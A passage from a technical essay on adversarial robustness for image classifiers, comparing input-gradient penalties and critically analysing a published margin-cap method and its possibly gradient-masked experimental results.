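The weight update also has to differentiate the denominator, which takes the most computation. A variant that needs less computation treats the denominator as a constant and recomputes it at each step. Its update widens the margins of the classes whose radius is too small, and widens them faster where the gradient is small, but it does not directly reduce the gradient.

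### A fixed weight or a true constraint

A fixed weight sets a price on steepness. A constraint sets a limit instead:

$$\text{minimise the mean cross-entropy subject to } G \le c$$

where $G$ might be the average squared norm of the margin gradients. The standard way to train with a constraint is to give it a multiplier $\mu$, which plays the part of $\lambda$ but changes during training. Each step updates the weights on the cross-entropy plus $\mu G$, and then updates the multiplier:

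$$\mu \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \mu + \eta\,(G - c)\}$$

with a small step size $\eta$. While the gradients are too steep, $\mu$ rises. Once they are below the threshold it falls, possibly to zero, at which point ordinary training resumes. A fixed-weight penalty keeps pushing however small the gradients already are, and it is hard to tell in advance what gradient norm a given $\lambda$ will produce.

Penalizing the gradient norm and constraining it have different effects even with two classes, linear logits and one image at distance $d$ from the boundary. If the margin gradient has norm $s$, the margin is $sd$ and the cross-entropy is $\log(1 + e^{-sd})$. With an added penalty of $\lambda s^2$ and $\lambda = 0.00745$, the total loss is lowest at $s = 4$ when $d = 0.5$. If training moves the boundary out to $d = 1$, the best $s$ drops to about 3. Under the constraint $s \le 4$, the best $s$ is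 4 at both distances, and once $s$ reaches 4, training can lower the cross-entropy only by moving the boundary further from the image.

The same case shows how a penalty that depends on the scale of the logits can enlarge a radius that is independent of that scale. As the distance $d$ grows, the cross-entropy falls at a rate of $s/(1+e^{sd})$, where $s$ is the slope. At a distance of 0.5, this rate is 0.48 for a slope of 4 and 0.00000008 for a slope of 40. Without a penalty, training can increase the slope until moving the boundary farther away barely reduces the loss. Penalizing the slope keeps it low enough that moving the boundary still reduces the loss appreciably.

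The first-order bound gives the threshold $\|g_y - g_j\|_q < (a_y - a_j)/\epsilon$, which, unlike a fixed $c$, scales with the logits. Imposing it exactly would require one constraint for each image and competing class, or 450,000 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and each multiplier would be updated only once per pass through the data. A misclassified image cannot satisfy its constraint for the predicted class, because the limit is negative and a norm cannot be, so the multiplier would grow until the network classified the image correctly. Averaging over images leaves a single multiplier, but then small gradients at some images can offset large ones at others.

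For convex problems, under mild conditions, every threshold on the gradient corresponds to some fixed penalty weight that gives the same solution. Training a deep network is not a convex problem, so this correspondence can fail.

### The loss gradient as a weighted sum of margin gradients

The most common gradient penalty does not mention margins. It penalises the input gradient of the loss, an idea that Drucker and LeCun introduced in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues obtain it from the first-order effect of an attack. If the loss is $\mathcal{L}$, their objective is

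$$\mathcal{L}(x) + \frac{\epsilon}{2} \|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)\|_q$$

To first order, this equals the average of the loss on the original image and the loss after an attack of size $\epsilon$. For small $\epsilon$, training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images therefore amounts to adding an l1 penalty on the loss gradient.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, square the norm. They replace the hard limit on the perturbation with a cost: the attacker may use any size $r$ but pays $r^2/(2\delta)$, where $\delta$ now stands for a positive constant. If the curvature of the loss is at most $C$, the attacker's net gain is at most

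$$r\,\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|_q + \frac{C r^2}{2} - \frac{r^2}{2\delta}$$

If $\delta < 1/C$, the largest value over all $r$ is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|_q^2$ with $\lambda = \delta/(1 - \delta C)$. In practice, one chooses $\lambda$ directly, without needing to know $\delta$ or $C$. The squared norm puts a larger share of the penalty on the images with the largest loss gradients than the plain norm does.

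This penalty connects to the bound through the earlier formula for the loss gradient, which follows from differentiating the cross-entropy in its margin form:

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j \neq y} p_j\,(g_y - g_j)$$

The formula shows that every wrong logit contributes to the loss gradient through the softmax normaliser, weighted by its own probability. Yu and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they object that cross-entropy sets the coefficients of the wrong logits to zero, so that a penalty on the loss gradient cannot restrain them.

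The weights do cause a different problem. With two classes the formula reduces to

$$\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\| = (1 - p_y)\,\|g_y - g_j\|$$

and the first factor shrinks as the network grows more confident. With a margin of 2 and a margin gradient of norm 4, the loss gradient has norm 0.48. Multiplying the logits by ten raises the margin gradient to 40 but lowers the loss gradient to 0.00000008. The penalty has all but vanished, and the distance to the boundary is still 0.5.

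For linear logits, the loss gradient at a fixed distance $d$ from the boundary has norm $s/(1 + e^{sd})$. As $s$ varies, this norm reaches its maximum of $0.28/d$ at a margin of about 1.28. A loss gradient of norm $N$ at a correctly classified image therefore implies that the boundary is at most $0.28/N$ away, but a small loss gradient can occur at any distance. The penalty acts at full strength only on images that the network misclassifies or is unsure about, where $1 - p_y$ is not small.

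Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compare this penalty with the cross-Lipschitz one by expanding the square:

$$\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|_2^2 = \sum_{j,k \neq y} p_j\, p_k\, \langle g_y - g_j,\ g_y - g_k \rangle$$

Both penalties sum terms over pairs of classes, but in this one every pair includes the true class, and only classes with a noticeable probability count. The paper presents this as sensible because only images near the decision boundary need smaller gradients. However, probability does not measure distance to the boundary. In the three-class example, the nearest class supplies only 23% of the squared norm.

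The table gives each penalty's value at that image, again with the two margin gradients at right angles. All gradient norms are squared, and the logit gradients have no shared slope.

| Penalty | Logits 5, 3, 1 | Logits 50, 30, 10 | Competing classes that count | Input gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Lipschitz | 121 | 12,089 | all, plus pairs of wrong classes | $K$ |
| Separate logit gradients | 181 | 18,133 | all | $K$ |
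| Runner-up's margin gradient | 16 | 1,600 | the one with the highest logit | 1 |
| Hinge on the radius, target 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | those nearer than the target | $K$ |
| Loss gradient | 0.28 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | all, weighted by probability | 1 |

The hinge is the only penalty unaffected by the scale of the logits. Cross-Lipschitz, the separate logit gradients and the runner-up's gradient all discourage large logits, counteracting cross-entropy's tendency to inflate them. The loss-gradient penalty encourages larger logits on images that are already classified with confidence, because inflating them lowers both the penalty and the cross-entropy. The cross-Lipschitz and separate-gradient penalties also don't depend on which class is the true one.

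### Double backpropagation

A penalty on an input gradient is unusual because the weight update needs the derivative of something that is already a derivative. Double backpropagation gets it with two backward passes. For the runner-up's margin the procedure is:

```
a = network(x)                                # logits for a batch of images
m = a[true class] - a[highest other class]    # one margin per image
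g = gradient(sum(m), x, keep_graph=True)      # first backward pass
loss = mean(cross_entropy(a, y)) + lam * mean(squared_norm(g))
step(weights, gradient(loss, weights))        # second backward pass
```

The option `keep_graph` makes the software record how it computed $g$, so that the second pass can work backwards through that computation to the weights. The update needs the derivative of each slope with respect to each weight, multiplied by the slopes, and the second pass computes that product without storing the full table of second derivatives. For a linear margin $\langle w, x \rangle$, the input gradient is $w$, the penalty is $\|w\|_2^2$, and the procedure reduces to ordinary weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each step. The method also works for ReLU networks because their slopes, as in the linear case, depend on the weights, even though they do not change with the pixels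 except at the kinks.

Taking the gradient of the summed margins over a batch gives each image its own gradient, because one image's pixels do not affect another image's margin. Batch normalisation, a common layer, breaks this independence by rescaling activations with the mean and variance of the current batch. Liu and Chan avoid this by computing the penalty with the layer in evaluation mode, where it uses stored averages.

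Computing the input gradient of one margin takes one backward pass. Covering all classes takes $K$ passes, one per logit, because the gradient of each margin is the difference between two logit gradients. That is ten passes for CIFAR-10 and a thousand for ImageNet. The single-gradient version is practical even on top of adversarial training. On a large CIFAR-10 network, Liu and Chan measured 2.46 seconds for a step of adversarial training alone and 3.22 seconds with their weighted-average penalty. A loss-gradient penalty took almost the same time, 3.21 seconds.

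### Random projections

A random combination of the logits can stand in for the full set of $K$ gradients. Draw a sign $v_k$ of +1 or −1 for each class, independently and with equal probability, and take the input gradient of $\sum_k v_k a_k$. When its squared norm is averaged over the draws, the cross terms cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_k v_k g_k\Big\|_2^2 = \sum_k \|g_k\|_2^2$$

The right-hand side is the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, which is also Liu and Chan's sum over classes. One backward pass therefore gives an estimate of this sum that is correct on average. Subtracting the mean of the signs from each sign before the backward pass removes the part of the gradient shared by all logits, and the expected value becomes $K/2$ times the cross-Lipschitz penalty at that image.

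An estimate from a single draw can be far from the true value. In the two-pixel example, equal signs give a squared norm of 362 and opposite signs give 2, while the true value is 182. With centred signs, the two estimates are 0 and 2, and the true value is 1. Much of this noise averages out over many thousands of training steps, but it makes individual updates less reliable. Random projections also estimate only sums of squares, so they cannot find the class with the smallest radius, which the hinge depends on.

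### Finite differences

Finlay and Oberman found that double backpropagation did not scale to large networks, and they replaced the second derivative with a difference between two losses. A first backward pass gives the loss gradient. Dividing it by its l2 norm gives a direction $u$ of length one, and then

$$\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)\|_2^2 \approx \left(\frac{\mathcal{L}(x + hu) - \mathcal{L}(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

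for a small step $h$, which they set to 0.01. The software treats $u$ as a constant, so an ordinary backward pass through the two losses yields the weight update. They report that this was about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for MNIST and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks.

The version for l-infinity attacks uses the sign of each slope, divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, as the direction. The result approximates the squared l1 norm of the gradient divided by the number of pixel values (3,072 for CIFAR-10), so the same $\lambda$ has a different strength in the two versions.

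The estimate differs from the gradient norm because the loss curves between the two points. In the two-class case with a margin of 2 and a slope of 4, a step of 0.01 gives an estimate of 0.485, while the true norm is 0.477. Finlay and Oberman regard this error as useful. Where the loss curves upwards along the step, the estimate is too high, so training also penalises the curvature, which the exact gradient norm at the image does not measure. This effect extends only a short distance from the image, because the step of 0.01 is a fiftieth of the usual l2 limit for CIFAR-10.

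In their experiments on CIFAR-10, ordinary training took about 2 hours, training with the penalty took about 5, and adversarial training with seven attack steps took between 11 and 12. On ImageNet, the penalty increased training time from 20 hours to about 33 on four GPUs.

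## Can a cap on the logit margin replace a bound on its gradient?

Every gradient penalty adds at least one extra pass through the network to each training step. At the AAAI conference in 2021, Li and colleagues proposed a method that computes no input gradient. They start from the bound on the margin gradient and arrive at a cap on the logit margin itself, which requires only the logits already computed during training. The method combines two terms. The probabilistically compact (PC) loss replaces cross-entropy and widens the gap between the true class's probability and the others, while a "logit constraint" is meant to keep the logit margin small.

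### Where adversarial images land

The method came from Li and colleagues' finding that attacks on CIFAR-10 mostly change the prediction to the class that was second most probable for the original image. Finding the smallest harmful perturbation for each of 10,000 test images would have taken too much computation, so they raised $\epsilon$ in small steps and examined the images that the model first misclassified at each step. They found the same tendency on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Larger FGSM perturbations moved more images to the third, fourth and fifth most probable classes, perhaps because a single large step overshoots the nearest boundary. MIM, which takes smaller steps, still mostly reached the second most probable class on CIFAR-10.

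Results on ImageNet independently support the pattern. Ozbulak and colleagues, in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, studied adversarial images that fool a second model as well as the one they were made for. Of these, 71% were classified into one of the five classes, out of a thousand, that were most probable for the unperturbed image.

Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. The smallest change in the probabilities that flips a prediction moves probability from the true class to the runner-up until the two tie. If the network's outputs can change only at a limited rate, a small perturbation can change the probabilities only slightly, so the runner-up is a likely class for the prediction to flip to. But another class may be nearer in pixel space, because the outputs may change faster towards it, as in the earlier three-class example.

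### The probabilistically compact loss

For an image with true class $y$, the PC loss is a hinge on each probability gap:

$$L_{pc} = \sum_{j \neq y} \max\{0,\ p_j + \xi - p_y\}$$

Training averages the loss over the images. The constant $\xi$ is the target gap between the probability of the correct class and that of each other class, and Li and colleagues set it to 0.995. In the opening cat example, where the probabilities are 0.813 for cat, 0.181 for dog and 0.005 for truck, the dog class adds 0.363 to the loss and the truck class adds 0.187.

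Li and colleagues contrast this loss with cross-entropy, which they describe as concerned only with the true class's probability. The PC loss is supposed to concentrate on the most probable wrong classes. With $\xi$ at 0.995, however, it hardly does so. A gap of 0.995 is impossible unless $p_y$ is at least 0.995, so below that value every term in the sum is positive and the maximum has no effect. Since the wrong classes' probabilities add up to $1 - p_y$, the loss for $K$ classes is then

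$$L_{pc} = K(1 - p_y) - (K-1)(1 - \xi)$$

which depends on nothing but $p_y$. Take two images with ten classes and a true-class probability of 0.6. In one, a single wrong class has the remaining 0.4, and in the other, nine wrong classes share it equally. The smallest probability gap is 0.2 in the first case and 0.56 in the second, but the PC loss is 3.955 in both. Only when $p_y$ lies between 0.995 and 0.9975 can the loss single out the more probable wrong classes, and above 0.9975 it is always zero. A smaller $\xi$ would make it more selective. With $\xi = 0.5$, the first image would have a loss of 0.3 and the second a loss of zero.

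Differentiating the simplified formula shows that, as long as $p_y$ is below 0.995, the gradient of the PC loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $K p_y$. With ten classes, an image whose true class has probability 0.9 counts nine times as much as under cross-entropy, and one whose true class has probability 0.001 counts a hundredth as much. Confident mistakes therefore have almost no influence on training, which probably explains why the method needs a warm-up. Li and colleagues train with cross-entropy for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) on greyscale images or 150 on colour images, and then for the same number of epochs with their own objective.

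They report that the loss widens the average gap between the true class and the most probable wrong class on test images, from 0.527 to 0.558 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.131 to 0.231 on Tiny ImageNet.

### From the gradient to the margin

A wide probability gap can still close quickly if the slopes are steep, so Li and colleagues add the logit constraint. They first show that a robust network needs a small margin gradient, and then replace that gradient with a finite difference. Let $\hat\delta$ be the worst perturbation of size $\epsilon$. Then

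$$\|\nabla m_j(x)\| \approx \frac{|m_j(x) - m_j(x+\hat\delta)|}{\epsilon}$$

The attack lowers the margin, and in a robust network the margin stays positive:

$$0 < m_j(x+\hat\delta) < m_j(x)$$

The drop in the margin is therefore smaller than the margin itself, which gives

$$\|\nabla m_j(x)\| < \frac{m_j(x)}{\epsilon}$$

To keep the gradient below some constant $C$, they require the right-hand side to be below $C$, so the margin must stay below $C' = \epsilon C$. Training should then minimise the PC loss subject to $|m_j(x)| < C'$ for every image. They turn this constraint into a penalty:

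$$L_{pc} + \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{x} \big(\max\{0,\ m_j(x)\} - C'\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training images, $L_{pc}$ is now the average over them, $j$ is the most probable wrong class for each image, and $\lambda$ is 0.05.

### The derivation assumes a robust network

The objections from here on are an analysis of these published equations. They do not come from experiments with the method.

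The finite difference matches the gradient only where the margin is nearly linear over the whole distance $\epsilon$. Suppose the margin is $1 + 0.1\sin(1000x_1)$, where $x_1$ is the value of one pixel. The margin never falls below 0.9, so no perturbation flips the prediction, but its slope at $x_1 = 0$ is 100. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ the derived bound would be 10, so even a perfectly robust network can violate it.

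A more serious problem is that the derivation assumes the margin stays positive under the worst perturbation, which is what it means for the network to be robust. It shows, to first order, that an already robust network has a margin gradient below $m_j(x)/\epsilon$, but it gives no way of making a network robust. The constraint then limits $m_j(x)/\epsilon$ without requiring the gradient to be smaller than this ratio.

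Without that requirement, a small margin places no limit on the gradient. Two lines are enough for a counterexample:

$$m(x) = 1000\,(x_1 - 0.5)$$
$$\text{at } x_1 = 0.501:\quad m(x) = 1, \quad \|\nabla m(x)\| = 1000$$

The margin is only 1, but a change of 0.001 to one pixel value reduces it to zero. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the worst perturbation lowers the margin to −9. The finite difference then correctly gives a gradient of 1,000, ten times the supposed bound of 100. Conversely, a margin of $100 + 10x_1$ exceeds any cap below 100, although no valid pixel value brings it near zero.

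In the first-order condition, $m_j(x)/\epsilon$ is the largest gradient norm that a robust network may have at the image $x$, so a smaller margin makes the condition harder to satisfy. With an l2 limit of $\epsilon = 0.5$, lowering the margin from 2 to 1 lowers the permitted gradient norm from 4 to 2. If the gradient norm shrinks by less than half, the prediction becomes easier to flip.

A network can also satisfy the cap by scaling down its logits, which leaves its decision boundaries unchanged. Liu and Chan note that in a plain network, without residual connections or normalisation layers, the size of the logits scales with the size of the weights. They also note that in a residual network, scaling the final layer is enough to change the size of the logits.

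With linear logits, a bound on the gradient eventually forces training to move the boundary away from the image, but a cap on the margin does not. A cap of 2 allows a slope of 4 when the boundary is 0.5 away and a slope of 40 when it is 0.05 away, so it allows the steepest slopes at the images that are easiest to flip. The cross-entropy is 0.127 in both cases, so moving the boundary farther away doesn't reduce the loss.

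Shafahi and colleagues had already asked whether shrinking the margin would also shrink its gradient. They trained on MNIST with label smoothing, which lowers the target probability of the true class below one and so favours small margins. Label smoothing alone reduced the margin gradient, but it reduced the margin by a larger proportion, and the network became slightly less robust.

### A constant pull instead of a threshold

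The penalty that Li and colleagues derive from a cap $C'$ on the logit margin does not enforce that cap. With $\lambda$ fixed, the term containing $C'$ is $-\lambda C'$, a constant whose gradient with respect to the weights is zero, so every value of $C'$ produces the same network. Li and colleagues report their settings for $\xi$ and $\lambda$ but not for $C'$, which makes sense if $C'$ has no effect. The rest of the penalty is linear in every positive margin. Its gradient with respect to the margin is 0.05 whether the margin is 0.1 or 100, so it keeps pushing the margin down for every correctly classified image.

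A penalty with an actual threshold would put $C'$ inside the maximum:

$$\frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_x \max\{0,\ m_j(x) - C'\}$$

This is zero for any margin up to $C'$. Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021), in *The Devil is in the Margin*, use a hinge of this kind for calibration, which is matching a network's stated confidence to its actual accuracy. They show that label smoothing acts approximately as a linear penalty on the distances between the largest logit and the others. Such a penalty has a constant derivative, so it always pushes towards equal logits and an uninformative prediction. Their hinge penalizes only distances above a chosen threshold. They tuned the threshold and kept the hinge's weight at 0.1 throughout.

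Li and colleagues also write the objective as a minimum over both the network's weights and $\lambda$, which would work backwards if taken literally. When the average margin exceeds $C'$, the minimum over non-negative $\lambda$ is at zero, so the penalty is switched off exactly when the network violates the constraint. When the average margin is below $C'$, the objective falls without limit as $\lambda$ grows. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the standard form, which minimises over the weights and maximises over $\lambda$. The slip has no practical effect here because Li and colleagues hold $\lambda$ fixed.

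For convex problems, a fixed $\lambda$ is largely equivalent to some threshold, even if nobody has calculated it, but Ramirez and colleagues give a simple example where this fails. The problem is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le 0.5$, and the solution is $x = \pi/6$. Minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead gives $\pi/2$ for any $c$ below 1, which violates the constraint, and 0 for any $c$ above 1, which makes the objective larger than necessary. No fixed penalty weight gives the right answer. Even where a suitable penalty weight exists, finding it can take many training runs. A systematic search needed seven in an experiment that required half of a network's weights to be zero.

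These objections apply to the method as published, and the code may differ from the paper's equations. According to the README of the authors' code repository, *PC LC*, the PC loss is in `hard_margin_loss.py`, the logit constraint is in `margin_loss_soft_logit.py`, and the network, again, needs a warm-up with cross-entropy. The README gives no formula for either term. If the second file contains a hinge with a threshold, the objection about $C'$ does not apply to the trained networks, though the objections to the derivation still do.

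### How the two terms oppose each other

The PC loss demands a probability gap of 0.995, and since $p_y/p_j = e^{a_y - a_j}$, the only way to get such a gap is with a large logit margin. Take ten classes and suppose that the nine wrong ones are equally likely. The gap reaches 0.995 when the true class has a probability of 0.9955 and each wrong class 0.0005, which corresponds to a logit margin of

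$$\log \frac{0.9955}{0.0005} \approx 7.6$$

With a hundred classes, the margin needed to reach the required gap rises to 9.9. It is smallest, at 6.0, when one wrong class has all the remaining probability. A threshold $C'$ below 6.0 would therefore conflict with the PC loss at every image.

The table shows how strongly each term acts on the true class's logit in the ten-class case. The PC loss and cross-entropy push the logit up, and the logit constraint pulls it down.

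| Logit margin | True class's probability | Push from PC loss | Push from cross-entropy | Pull from logit constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.451 | 2.48 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.858 | 1.21 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.978 | 0.21 | 0.022 | 0.05 |
| 7.5 | 0.995 | 0.049 | 0.0050 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0 | 0.0030 | 0.05 |
| 15 | 0.999997 | 0 | 0.0000028 | 0.05 |

At small margins, the PC loss is up to fifty times as strong as the constraint. The two balance at a margin of about 7.5, and the PC loss stops acting at 7.6. So for a single image whose logits can move freely, the constraint barely changes where the margin settles. The balance also does not depend on the distance to the decision boundary, because both terms contain only the logits.

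### What a cap can still do

The best argument for the method is that it limits the growth of the logits. A larger margin always lowers the cross-entropy, if only slightly, so the warm-up can leave many images with margins far above 7.6. The PC loss has zero gradient at these margins, but the constraint reduces them. This could help with the problem that Liu and Chan's penalty addresses, in which training lowers the loss by enlarging the logits instead of moving the boundary.

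A cap can interrupt this process when the same slope determines the margins of several images. Suppose the margin is linear and two training images lie at distances of 1 and 0.1 from the boundary. With a slope of 75, their margins are 75 and 7.5, so both losses are small and training barely moves the boundary. If a true threshold held the first margin at 7.5, the slope would be 7.5 and the closer image would have a margin of only 0.75. Its loss would then be large, and training could reduce it only by moving the boundary away from the image. The constant pull of 0.05 is much weaker than a true threshold. With the boundary fixed, it would let the slope settle near 50 in the ten-class setting of the table. A deep network can also avoid the effect of a cap altogether, because its slope can differ from image to image.

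Liu and Chan's experiments with weight decay, another way to limit logit growth, give this argument some support. When they raised the strength of weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.01 in a fully connected network trained on MNIST, accuracy under 20-step PGD with an l-infinity limit of 0.1 rose from 4.7% to 48.4%, and the average first-order l2 radius on test images grew from 0.79 to 1.31. A further increase to 0.1 lowered accuracy under this attack to 34.1%. On CIFAR-10, the change from 0.0001 to 0.01 raised accuracy under a ten-step attack only from 0.5% to 4.2% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 83.0% to 55.8%. Weight decay also shrinks the weights in every layer, which a cap on the margin does not require, so part of the gain may be unrelated to the size of the logits.

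The cap also has a valid role in the original chain of inequalities if something else makes the network robust. When the first-order condition holds at an image and the margin is below $C'$, the two together give

$$\|\nabla m_j(x)\| < \frac{m_j(x)}{\epsilon} < \frac{C'}{\epsilon}$$

For example, adversarial training might supply the first inequality, and a hinge with a threshold might supply the second. With $C' = 7.6$ and an l2 perturbation limit of 0.5, the gradient norm would then be below 15.2. But this second bound gives the image no protection beyond what the first provides. At an image with a margin of 2, a gradient norm just under 15.2 would put the boundary about 0.13 away, roughly a quarter of the perturbation limit.

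## What do the experiments with margin caps show?

Li and colleagues report large gains in robustness. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with the PC loss and the logit constraint had 27.6% accuracy under PGD with an l-infinity limit of 0.04, while the same network trained with cross-entropy had 0%. The derivation of the margin cap gives little reason to expect such gains, though the method could work for reasons the derivation misses. Whether the gain is real depends on how well the attacks searched for adversarial examples.

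### The set-up and the main results

The experiments cover seven datasets. Three contain small greyscale images: MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The other four are in colour: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Tiny ImageNet. Li and colleagues used LeNet-5, a small network from 1998, for the greyscale images and VGG-13, a larger 13-layer network, for the colour images. They trained the baseline networks on cross-entropy for as many epochs as the new method's warm-up and main phase combined.

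On unaltered images, the method lowered accuracy slightly on CIFAR-10, from 91.6% to 91.2%, and left it at 99.2% on MNIST. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. For the last two rows, Li and colleagues computed the perturbations on a ResNet-56 and applied them to the VGG-13.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Limit 0.04 | Limit 0.12 | Limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 53.1 | 30.3 | 18.7 |
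| BIM, 10 steps | 29.0 | 21.0 | 20.0 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 27.6 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| MIM, 40 steps | 34.3 | 32.7 | 32.4 |
| PGD from another network | 42.2 | 38.0 | 35.6 |
| MIM from another network | 42.0 | 16.3 | 11.2 |

The cross-entropy network had 0.0% accuracy under BIM, PGD and MIM at all three limits. These limits are large, ranging from 10.2/255, somewhat above the customary 8/255, to 51/255. On MNIST at the customary limit of 0.3, accuracy under PGD was 39.7% with the new objective and 0.8% with cross-entropy. On Fashion-MNIST at the same limit, it was only 4.6% with the new objective and 0.0% with cross-entropy.

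The gain also depended on the network. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 to compare their method with guided complement entropy (GCE), a 2019 loss by Chen and colleagues that evens out the probabilities of the wrong classes. The ResNet-56's accuracy under PGD at 0.04 was 10.2%, compared with 27.6% for the VGG-13, while GCE had reached 5.9%. Under C&W, the ResNet-56's accuracy was 3.3%.

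For CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, Li and colleagues reduced the limits to between 0.005 and 0.015 and the number of attack steps to ten.

| Accuracy (%) | No attack | PGD, 0.005 | PGD, 0.015 | MIM, 0.015 | SPSA, 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 40.2 | 11.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100, GCE | 64.5 | 24.4 | 9.1 | 7.4 | 11.5 |
| CIFAR-100, new method | 67.7 | 56.7 | 52.6 | 48.9 | 22.1 |
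| Tiny ImageNet, cross-entropy | 38.2 | 11.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, GCE | 32.8 | 8.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, new method | 37.7 | 24.8 | 15.8 | 14.6 | 16.2 |

The cross-entropy baseline on CIFAR-100 is suspiciously poor. Its accuracy on unaltered images is only 40.2%, 24 percentage points lower than the GCE network's, so GCE is the fairer comparison on that dataset. The results under SPSA, an attack that uses no gradients, raise a larger doubt about the new method's 52.6%.

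### Adding adversarial training

Li and colleagues also combined their objective with adversarial training, aiming to show that their method could add to it rather than outperform it. Half of each batch consisted of images perturbed with FGSM for the greyscale datasets and with five steps of PGD for CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.04, the combination kept 33.7% accuracy under PGD, compared with 11.4% for adversarial training with cross-entropy. However, 11.4% is very low for adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD at 8/255, and the slightly larger limit of 0.04 does not explain the gap. For the model from the 2024 paper on pixel-reweighted adversarial training, linear interpolation between the accuracies at 8/255 and 16/255 gives about 35% at 0.04. Adversarial training alone may therefore achieve roughly what Li and colleagues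 obtained from the combination.

The MNIST baseline is weaker still. Adversarial training with FGSM left 3.2% accuracy under PGD at 0.3, and the combination left 72.3%. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which was trained on PGD images, kept 93.2% under a 40-step attack at the same limit, according to Shafahi and colleagues. Training on one-step attacks often gives no protection against iterative ones, so Li and colleagues' observation that their method alone outperforms it on greyscale images is weak evidence for the method.

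### Do the results show gradient masking?

Li and colleagues give three reasons to think their method does not mask gradients: iterative attacks succeed more often than FGSM, white-box attacks succeed more often than black-box ones, and success rises with the size of the perturbation until it is close to 100%. Each claim holds for only some of their results.

On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 0.04, the iterative attacks beat FGSM by a wide margin. But at 0.2, FGSM beats MIM, leaving 18.7% accuracy against 32.4% for MIM after forty steps. On SVHN at 0.2, FGSM beats all three iterative attacks, leaving 17.1% accuracy against 17.6% for BIM, 21.0% for PGD and 26.0% for MIM. Poorly tuned attacks may explain part of this. On KMNIST at 0.2, FGSM also beats BIM on the ordinary cross-entropy network, leaving 1.8% accuracy against 28.7%.

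The comparison of white-box and black-box attacks is more worrying. On CIFAR-10, MIM reduces accuracy to 32.7% at 0.12 and 32.4% at 0.2 when it uses the network's own gradients, but to 16.3% and 11.2% when it uses the gradients of a separate ResNet-56. Another network's gradients should not be a better guide to this network's decision boundary than its own. On SVHN at 0.2, MIM images from the other network reduce accuracy to 16.2%, lower than any white-box attack in the tests does.

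The same problem appears on CIFAR-100 with SPSA, a gradient-free attack. At a perturbation size of 0.015, the network trained with the new method kept 52.6% accuracy under PGD and 48.9% under MIM, but SPSA lowered it to 22.1%, which is an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy. PGD therefore missed adversarial images for about 30% of the test set. SPSA was weaker than PGD on the cross-entropy and GCE networks, as expected, so the reversal occurred only on the network trained with the new method.

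Larger perturbations do not reliably help the attacks either. When the perturbation limit on CIFAR-10 grows fivefold, accuracy under PGD falls from 27.6% to 7.5%, as is normal, but accuracy under MIM falls only from 34.3% to 32.4%. On CIFAR-100, tripling the limit lowers accuracy under PGD only from 56.7% to 52.6%. PGD's success rate is also well below 100% on MNIST at a limit of 0.3, where the network still classifies 39.7% of the images correctly.

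The C&W results suggest that some attacks stopped too early. On MNIST, the network kept 78.0% accuracy under C&W with 100 iterations and 30.1% with 1,000. All the other attack results in the two tests are identical, so they almost certainly concern the same network. For the cross-entropy network, the same change lowered accuracy from 42.2% to zero. C&W normally doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, so with enough iterations it should succeed on every image. The remaining accuracy measures how often the attack failed to find a perturbation. The same objection applies to the 30.2% accuracy that Li and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 under 100 iterations.

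Other results point away from masking. On MNIST at 0.3, SPSA leaves 95.7% accuracy and PGD only 39.7%. PGD is also the stronger attack on KMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and slightly stronger on Tiny ImageNet. White-box PGD lowers accuracy more than PGD from another network at every limit on all five datasets where Li and colleagues compared them. But their version of SPSA was weak on MNIST. At 0.3 it left the undefended cross-entropy network with 72.9% accuracy, where PGD left 0.8%, so its failure against the defended network doesn't rule out masking.

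Masking is therefore likely on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and less clear on the other datasets. The symptoms do not prove masking, and we cannot infer from them how much accuracy would remain under a better attack.

### What the tests leave out

Li and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein had released earlier in 2020. They also did not train a network with the PC loss alone, so their results don't show how much the cap contributes. The PC loss is by far the stronger of the two terms at small margins, so the cap may have contributed little to the gains. The results tables give a single figure for each setting, with no indication of how much it would vary between training runs.

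The authors' code is public in the *PC LC* repository, but a web search turns up no independent re-evaluation of the method.

A re-evaluation would need more than PGD with default settings. As Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, note, AutoAttack often takes longer to run than the model took to train. They propose a single attack that raises $p_{\max} - p_y$, where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most probable wrong class. This is the gap that the PC loss trains to be wide, with its sign reversed. The gradient of this quantity is

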